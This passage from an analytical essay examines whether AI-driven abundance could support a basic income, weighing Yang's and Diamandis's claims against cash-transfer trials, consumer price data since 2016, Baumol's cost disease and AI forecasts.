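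Paying $1,000 a month to 267 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is a tenth of American output and nearly half of the roughly $7 trillion that the federal government spent in 2025. Yang now considers $1,000 too low and thinks $2,000 might be necessary, which would cost $6.4 trillion a year.

These totals overstate the burden. A well-off person who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing overall. If the economy grew tenfold, $3.2 trillion would be only 1 per cent of it. But both points depend on the government collecting the money, and Yang called it "vanishingly unlikely" that government would get its act together, although he sees some chance of a political upset in 2028.

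Yang looks to rich individuals instead. One might give $100 million or $500 million to a single region, show that a basic income works there, and inspire other donors and eventually the government. His model is Michael and Susan Dell's gift of about $6 billion to children's savings accounts, at $250 a child. The Dells' pledge was national, though Yang placed the children in the Texas area. The sum covers about 25 million children, over three times as many as live in Texas.

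This could work as a demonstration, since $500 million would pay about 41,000 people $1,000 a month for a year. But it could not fund a national basic income. The Dells' gift would cover one for less than a day. Musk became the first trillionaire when SpaceX went public in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). His first trillion dollars would last less than four months, even if he could sell all his shares without lowering their price.

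Yang rejects a wealth tax because he thinks billionaires would all move to Switzerland or somewhere similar. That is a serious problem for a single state such as California, but less so for the federal government, which taxes American citizens wherever they live and charges many rich people an exit tax if they give up their citizenship.

Alexander Wissner-Gross pressed Yang on whether cash was the right policy. He would rather flood the market with housing, energy and health care until a subscription of perhaps $100 a month covered the basics. Yang was in favour, but said the government can put money in bank accounts much faster than anyone can get permits for skyscrapers. He is surely right about timing, though cash alone would do little for housing. If every tenant has another $1,000 a month and nobody builds more homes, landlords will take some of it through higher rents.

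### Who owns the machines

Wissner-Gross's other suggestion was "universal basic equity", in which everyone receives dividends from a public fund. Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982 and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. A fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $80 trillion, roughly the value of all listed American companies, to give every American adult $12,000 a year. If AI multiplied the value of those companies by ten, a tenth of their shares would be enough. Universal basic equity may best fit the future Musk describes, because the payments would grow with the machines' profits. But somebody would have to give up the shares, or the government would have to buy them before they became so valuable.

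Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, thinks this kind of political choice will decide the outcome. In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036. Khosla accepted the prediction "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In a 2024 essay, Khosla argued that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor made human brainpower more useful, while AI replaces it. Productivity could then rise enough to support everyone comfortably, even as wages fell and a small elite took most of the gains. He favours a basic income but doesn't predict that governments will adopt one.

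Diamandis has a good reply. He told Musk in March that competition among many new companies would drive prices down, so their owners couldn't keep the gains. Historical evidence supports him. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. But most of those consumers had wages to spend. Competition also limits profits less for people who own scarce things that AI needs, such as land, power stations and the most advanced chip factories.

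Companies won't necessarily have to share their profits to have customers, because they can sell to one another and to the rich. A company that builds data centres, for example, doesn't depend on laid-off workers to buy them.

Kotler and Diamandis write in *Technology Solved Scarcity* that smartphones have made nearly seven billion people multimillionaires, measured by access to capabilities. But people can't sell that access to pay the rent, the way a multimillionaire can sell assets. In the Yang episode, Salim Ismail separated poverty of access, which AI can reduce, from poverty of power, which includes a lack of ownership and gets worse if AI concentrates power.

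### What cash trials have found

Dave Blundin fears that people who are paid not to work quickly lose the motivation to work, and he would rather subsidise wages. A basic income isn't quite payment for not working, since people keep it when they take a job. Yang met a woman in Iowa who was afraid to volunteer at a church bake sale in case somebody saw that she was healthy and she lost her disability payments. With a basic income, she could have volunteered without risking that income.

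One of the largest American cash trials gives Blundin some support. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, chose 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois at random and gave them $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and cut work by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent more time on leisure and didn't find better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers found no clear overall rise in the number who did.

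That drop in work is modest for such a large payment, and much smaller than the collapse Blundin fears. The results also fall well short of the explosion in entrepreneurship that Ismail and Yang predict. Recipients spent about $310 more a month, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport. They felt less stress in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second.

A German trial with results published in 2025 was more encouraging. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid just over 100 single people €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, and were more satisfied with their lives. The sample was small, and the recipients started with higher incomes than those in Texas and Illinois, so the two results don't really conflict.

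Ismail told Yang that Manitoba tried a basic income in the 1970s with "staggeringly" good results, and that the government cancelled it after realising that people no longer needed government. This is mostly legend. The payments shrank as a family's earnings rose, so they were not a universal basic income. The experiment ended amid high inflation, rising costs and a change of government, before anyone had properly analysed the data. When the economist Evelyn Forget studied the health records decades later, she did find that hospital visits had fallen by 8.5 per cent.

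None of these experiments came close to testing a world without jobs. The recipients could find work if they wanted it, and they knew that the money would stop. In most places, there were too few recipients to change rents or wages, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to support them. The trials measured how much people work when they have a little more freedom to choose, whereas Musk and Yang are talking about people who can no longer get work.

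### Plenty without purpose

People could still struggle even if the money does arrive. *We Are as Gods* has a chapter called "The Paradise Paradox", a phrase for the psychological strain of material plenty, according to the introduction to Diamandis in *Peter Diamandis States We Are Gods But Just Don’t Know It!*. Kotler, his co-author, is the more worried of the two. He believes comfort can wear away the conditions that sustain a sense of purpose, according to the description of *A World Without Scarcity*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Brain in a Vat.

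His main illustration is Universe 25, an experiment that the ethologist John Calhoun began in 1968. Calhoun put eight mice in a pen with plenty of food and water and no predators. The population grew to about 2,200, then stopped breeding and died out. *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods* (Danaylov, 2026) describes the pen as having unlimited space and blames the collapse on "the absence of challenge and meaning".

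The pen was about 2.6 metres square and held more than 300 mice per square metre at the population's peak, so crowding is a much simpler explanation than boredom. Calhoun thought that too many young mice had survived for the number of social roles available, and that those left out became violent or withdrew. If the experiment has any lesson for people, it is closer to Yang's worry about graduates who can't get a first job than to Kotler's worry about comfort.

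Research on people is more useful. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. But they were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

Money without work seems to do little harm. More than five years after winning, Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players. Unemployment may hurt partly because people feel ashamed. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they officially retired, even though they had no job before or after. People would not need to feel this shame if nobody had a job.

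But shame is only part of the explanation. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where few people could work. They gave some participants a simple survey job and others the same amount of money without work. The job improved well-being substantially more than the money did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Refugee camps offer little else to do, so the effect might be smaller in a rich country with clubs, sports and universities. Still, of these studies, the experiment comes closest to the world Musk predicts, and it suggests that cheques alone would leave many people worse off than a job with the same pay.

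Diamandis and Kotler answer that abundance eliminates only "low-leverage work" and leaves people the parts that need judgement, taste and vision. That may suit entrepreneurs, but Yang guesses that entrepreneurship is wrong for 80 per cent of people. The refugees' job gave them something to do and a reason to do it, without requiring great vision.

Yang's own idea is closer to that. He would give people credits, which he calls "wellness bucks", for tutoring children, visiting nursing homes or going to the gym. They could spend the credits on things like a ticket to a game. Wissner-Gross asked whether this amounted to a central scheme for shaping behaviour, and Yang said that towns or other local groups could run it. Diamandis suggested churches. Whoever runs it will have to decide which activities earn credits, and will have an employer's kind of power over people who depend on the credits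 for more than occasional treats.

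## Have prices fallen as the argument predicts?

Once machines do the work, how much income people need will depend on what things cost. Diamandis made a testable forecast of prices in a July 2016 essay called *Why the Cost of Living Is Poised to Plummet in the Next 20 Years*. He predicted that housing, transport, food, health care, clothing, education and entertainment would keep getting cheaper until they cost almost nothing. He called the result "technological socialism", meaning that technology would take care of people's needs. The forecast runs to July 2036 and has just passed its halfway point.

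Diamandis expected self-driving taxis to make getting around five to ten times cheaper than owning a car, because riders would have no car to insure, repair or park. Self-driving cars and virtual reality would also let people move away from their jobs to places where homes are cheap, and 3D printers would build the houses. Vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked trays, would save on transport and storage by growing food near the people who eat it. AI would diagnose diseases and robots would perform surgery. Online courses and AI tutors would replace expensive teaching, and solar panels would supply cheap energy. Streaming had already made much entertainment nearly free. Automated factories are the obvious way to make clothing cheaper, since sewing still takes a lot of human labour.

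### Ten years of prices

The US consumer price index tracks what urban households pay for the things they usually buy. Its levels for July 2016 come from *CPI Detailed Report* (Crawford, Church and Akin, 2016), and those for October 2026 come from the *Consumer Price Index News Release* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Average hourly earnings in the private sector also rose, by 48.3 per cent, from $25.69 in July 2016 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2016) to $38.10 in November 2026 (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026). The last column of the table uses both prices and wages to show how much longer or shorter an average employee has to work to buy the same thing.

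| Category | Change in price | Change in working time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Household energy | +51.3% | +2% |
| Transport | +50.2% | +1% |
| Housing | +47.7% | 0% |
| Food | +42.3% | −4% |
| **All items** | **+40.3%** | **−5%** |
| Education | +32.5% | −11% |
| Medical care | +28.2% | −14% |
| Recreation | +25.1% | −16% |
| Clothing | +12.5% | −24% |
| Communication | −7.0% | −37% |

The figures for clothing and medical care are slightly off. Shops discount clothes in July, so the true rise in clothing prices is smaller. The bureau later corrected some of its July 2016 drug prices, which affects the medical care figure.

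All seven of Diamandis's categories cost more in dollars than when he wrote. Housing, transport and food, which make up three-quarters of the index, rose faster than prices in general. Only communication, which he didn't list, got cheaper.

Measuring prices in working time is a fairer test, because a forecast about the cost of living shouldn't fail just because the dollar lost value. On that measure, clothing is about a quarter cheaper, and recreation and medical care are about 15 per cent cheaper. These gains are real but far from steep. If "plummet" means a fall of 90 per cent in 20 years at a steady rate, prices should already be down by 68 per cent. For housing to be down 90 per cent by July 2036, its price would now have to fall by about 21 per cent a year.

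Diamandis could reply that these technologies are still in the deceptive stage of the six Ds, when repeated doubling seems to produce nothing. That reply is fair for robotaxis, which can't affect a national price index while they serve only some cities, but several of his mechanisms have already been tried.

Millions of Americans no longer need to live near an office because they can work remotely, but housing has still become more expensive. Americans did about 7 per cent of their paid workdays at home in 2019 and have done more than a quarter of them there since the pandemic. The economists John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland estimated in 2022 that remote work explained more than half of the 24 per cent rise in American house prices since late 2019, because people who work at home want more room.

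Vertical farming has gone badly. Bowery Farming closed in 2024 and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Their lamps used expensive electricity to replace free sunlight, which cancelled much of the saving on transport. Robotaxis work, but in a 2025 comparison by the price-tracking firm Obi, Waymo rides in San Francisco cost an average of $20.43, compared with $14.44 for a Lyft with a human driver. Waymo charges what riders will pay, so its fares could fall a long way once it has serious competition.

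The index also misses things that people get free. In surveys that Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019, the median American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. The answers are hypothetical and probably too high, but the benefit is clearly large. This benefit gives little support to the 2016 forecast, though, because search engines were already free then.

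### Where the thesis has done well

The evidence is much better for energy technology. *Proof of Abundance… And How to Survive It*, from Diamandis's newsletter, puts the world's renewable capacity at 5.15 terawatts, with solar accounting for 75 per cent of the latest additions. It also prices a lithium battery at $10,000 in 1991 and less than $100 today. Those prices are per kilowatt-hour of storage, not per battery, but the 99 per cent fall is about right. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that power from new large solar farms cost 4.3 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 per cent less than in 2010.

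Computing has also continued to get cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chip performance per dollar grows by about 30 per cent a year, which is slower than Moore's law but compounds to nearly fourteenfold in a decade. Internet access spread from roughly 3.4 billion people in 2016 to 6 billion in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day. By that definition, 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990 and about 800 million in 2025, even though the world's population grew by nearly 3 billion. Most of the fall came before 2016, and much of it was in China, where farm reforms and factory jobs raised incomes. Technology helped mainly by making workers more productive, whereas Diamandis expects AI to help in a different way.

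The goals of 2012 have also not yet been met. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that 2.1 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water in 2024. United Nations agencies estimated that about 673 million people were hungry that year, more than in 2015. War, bad government and poverty cause most hunger, and cheaper technology doesn't remove them by itself.

AI is the best example of demonetization. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* found that the price of a model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, about 280-fold. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, which is faster than the price of solar panels or computer chips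 ever fell.

### The bill for AI

Spending on AI can stay high even when prices fall. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is nearly eight times what the average American employee earns in an eight-hour day.

One reason is that researchers want the best model available rather than a fixed level of performance, and the best model costs far more than one that matches last year's. They also run many more tasks. If the price of a task falls fiftyfold and people run 500 times as many, the bill grows tenfold.

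This isn't a failure of the thesis. OpenAI presumably thinks the work is worth the money, and its own cost is probably below the list price. A researcher with $2,400 of AI a day has an abundance of something nobody could buy in 2016. But AI labour at the frontier isn't nearly free yet, and people without that budget will have to use less of it or wait for cheaper models.

AI's growth has also made memory chips scarcer, because data centres need the same ones as phones and computers. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026, the market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of memory capacity. Smartphones are the favourite example of the thesis's supporters, and IDC expects their average price to be about 29 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025.

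The cheapest phones are affected most. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Many of the phones no longer shipped would have gone to the poor people whom *Abundance* calls the "rising billion".

The memory shortage will probably end. Memory makers earn more when prices are high, so they build factories, and past shortages have ended in gluts. But new factories take years to build, and relief could come late if AI companies keep outbidding phone makers for the output.

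### An $80,000 house and half an electricity bill

In his August 2026 newsletter on public trust, Diamandis described results that people would notice, including a 3D printer building a $400,000 house for $80,000 and AI halving an electricity bill by optimising the grid. Both are specific enough to check in 2036, when the older forecast can also be checked.

Cutting the price of a $400,000 house to $80,000 looks very hard. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Home Builders, the plot made up about 14 per cent of the price of a new American house and construction about 64 per cent. Framing, the part that printed walls mostly replace, was about a sixth of the construction cost. On a $400,000 house, the plot would cost roughly $55,000 and the frame $43,000. A printer that made the frame for nothing would cut the price to $357,000. At a price of $80,000, the builder would have $25,000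 left after buying the plot to cover the foundations, roof, plumbing, wiring, windows, kitchen and any profit.

Robots that did all the building work would help much more than a printer, and a small house might then be possible for $80,000 where land costs almost nothing. So far, builders have used printing for ordinary houses sold at typical prices. The construction firm ICON printed the walls of 100 houses near Austin, Texas, which sold for roughly $450,000 to $600,000.

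Halving the electricity bill is more plausible. Household energy costs 51 per cent more than in 2016, so half of today's bill would be only about a quarter below the 2016 level. But generating electricity accounts for about 60 per cent of the American price, and delivering it through wires accounts for the other 40. If the cost of wires stayed the same, generation would have to get 83 per cent cheaper to halve the bill. AI could reduce the need for new wires by shifting demand away from peak hours, but customers will be paying for the existing ones for decades.

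Diamandis also wants health care to cost the average American a tenth as much. Spending is about $15,000 a person, so this would reduce it to about $1,500. Whether that is possible depends largely on how much of the work still needs people.

### Why some prices resist

In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why work that needs people becomes more expensive. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now makes far more in an hour. Factories can therefore pay more, and orchestras have to raise wages too or lose their musicians. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Labour cost per unit grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus growth in output per hour. American wages have grown by almost 4 per cent a year since 2016, so the labour cost of a haircut rose at that rate if the barber worked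 no faster, while a factory whose output per hour grew as fast as wages had no increase in labour cost per item.

Some Bureau of Labor Statistics figures fit this well. Since July 2016, prices have risen 22 per cent for new vehicles but 71 per cent for vehicle maintenance and repair. Groceries have risen 36 per cent, and food away from home, which somebody has to cook and often serve, has risen 52 per cent. Medical care and education fit less well, since both rose more slowly than wages. Governments set or influence many of their prices, which may partly explain this.

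AI and robots could cure much of the cost disease by reducing the labor needed for repair, cooking and tutoring, as machines did in manufacturing. This is the strongest reason to think the next ten years could differ from the last ten. But if machines do $80 worth of a $100 service for free, the customer still pays the other $20, and that part keeps rising with wages. For some services, customers are paying for the person. Even if robots could play a string quartet perfectly, many people would still buy tickets to hear four humans play it. If AI pushed wages down, human services would become cheaper, but the people providing them would be poorer.

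Land is a harder obstacle. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found in 2017 that rising land prices explained about 80 per cent of the increase in house prices in 14 rich countries since the Second World War. Robots could get more use out of land by building taller and digging cheap tunnels, and self-driving cars make long commutes easier to bear. But none of this creates more plots within a short walk of Central Park, and if AI makes people richer, they will bid more for the existing ones.

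The law often prevents taller buildings. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, whose 2025 book is also called *Abundance*, blame slow permits and restrictive zoning for much of America's shortage of homes and clean energy. Leyden replies in *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance* that reform alone won't bring abundance and that the new technologies matter too. He expects energy to become cheap and bioengineering to make health care cheaper. Both arguments are right, since a cheap solar farm is no use without permission to connect to the grid. Diamandis wants government to enable cheaper health care and then get out of the way.

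AI could check a building plan against the rules in minutes, which would remove a lot of delay, but it can't make homeowners vote for flats next door when the housing shortage raises the value of their houses. Some medical rules would also cause delays even with perfect software, because measuring five-year survival after a treatment takes five years.

Finally, people want some goods because others lack them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in 1976, and examples include a place at the most famous university and a seat in the front row. *Proof of Abundance… And How to Survive It* lists two-carat lab-grown diamonds, now under $1,000, among its proofs. They are a bargain for anyone who likes diamonds, but a buyer who wants to show off wealth now needs a mined stone or something else rare. Robots can't fix this, because making a positional good plentiful removes the scarcity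 people were paying for. Nobody needs such goods to live, so they don't threaten the modest goal of 2012, but they rule out Musk's future in which everyone has everything they want.

### How soon AI could change this

AI has less than ten years left to make the 2016 forecast come true. Musk predicted in episode 220 that AGI would arrive in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, he looks wrong, though progress has been fast. In the same November report, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. AGI should be able to complete most of the rest, as well as projects that take months.

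The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later date. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. AI could make many services cheap long before it outperforms professionals in every such occupation. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the improvement that OpenAI measured. Even so, the experts' median is 14 years after Diamandis's deadline.

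Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the arrival of a capability matters less than how quickly people and organisations change. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of the work in health care and education is open-ended.

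History mostly supports them. American factories had electric motors by the 1890s, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors. But institutions can move fast in an emergency. American patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, had about 840,000 remote appointments in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2020, after the government relaxed its rules. A public angry about the cost of living might push governments to act that quickly again.

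Physical things take longer to replace than rules. The United States completes about one new home a year for every hundred that exist. If $80,000 houses went on sale tomorrow and builders kept to that pace, about nine in ten American homes in 2036 would be homes that already exist today, although competition from the new houses would lower the price of the older ones.
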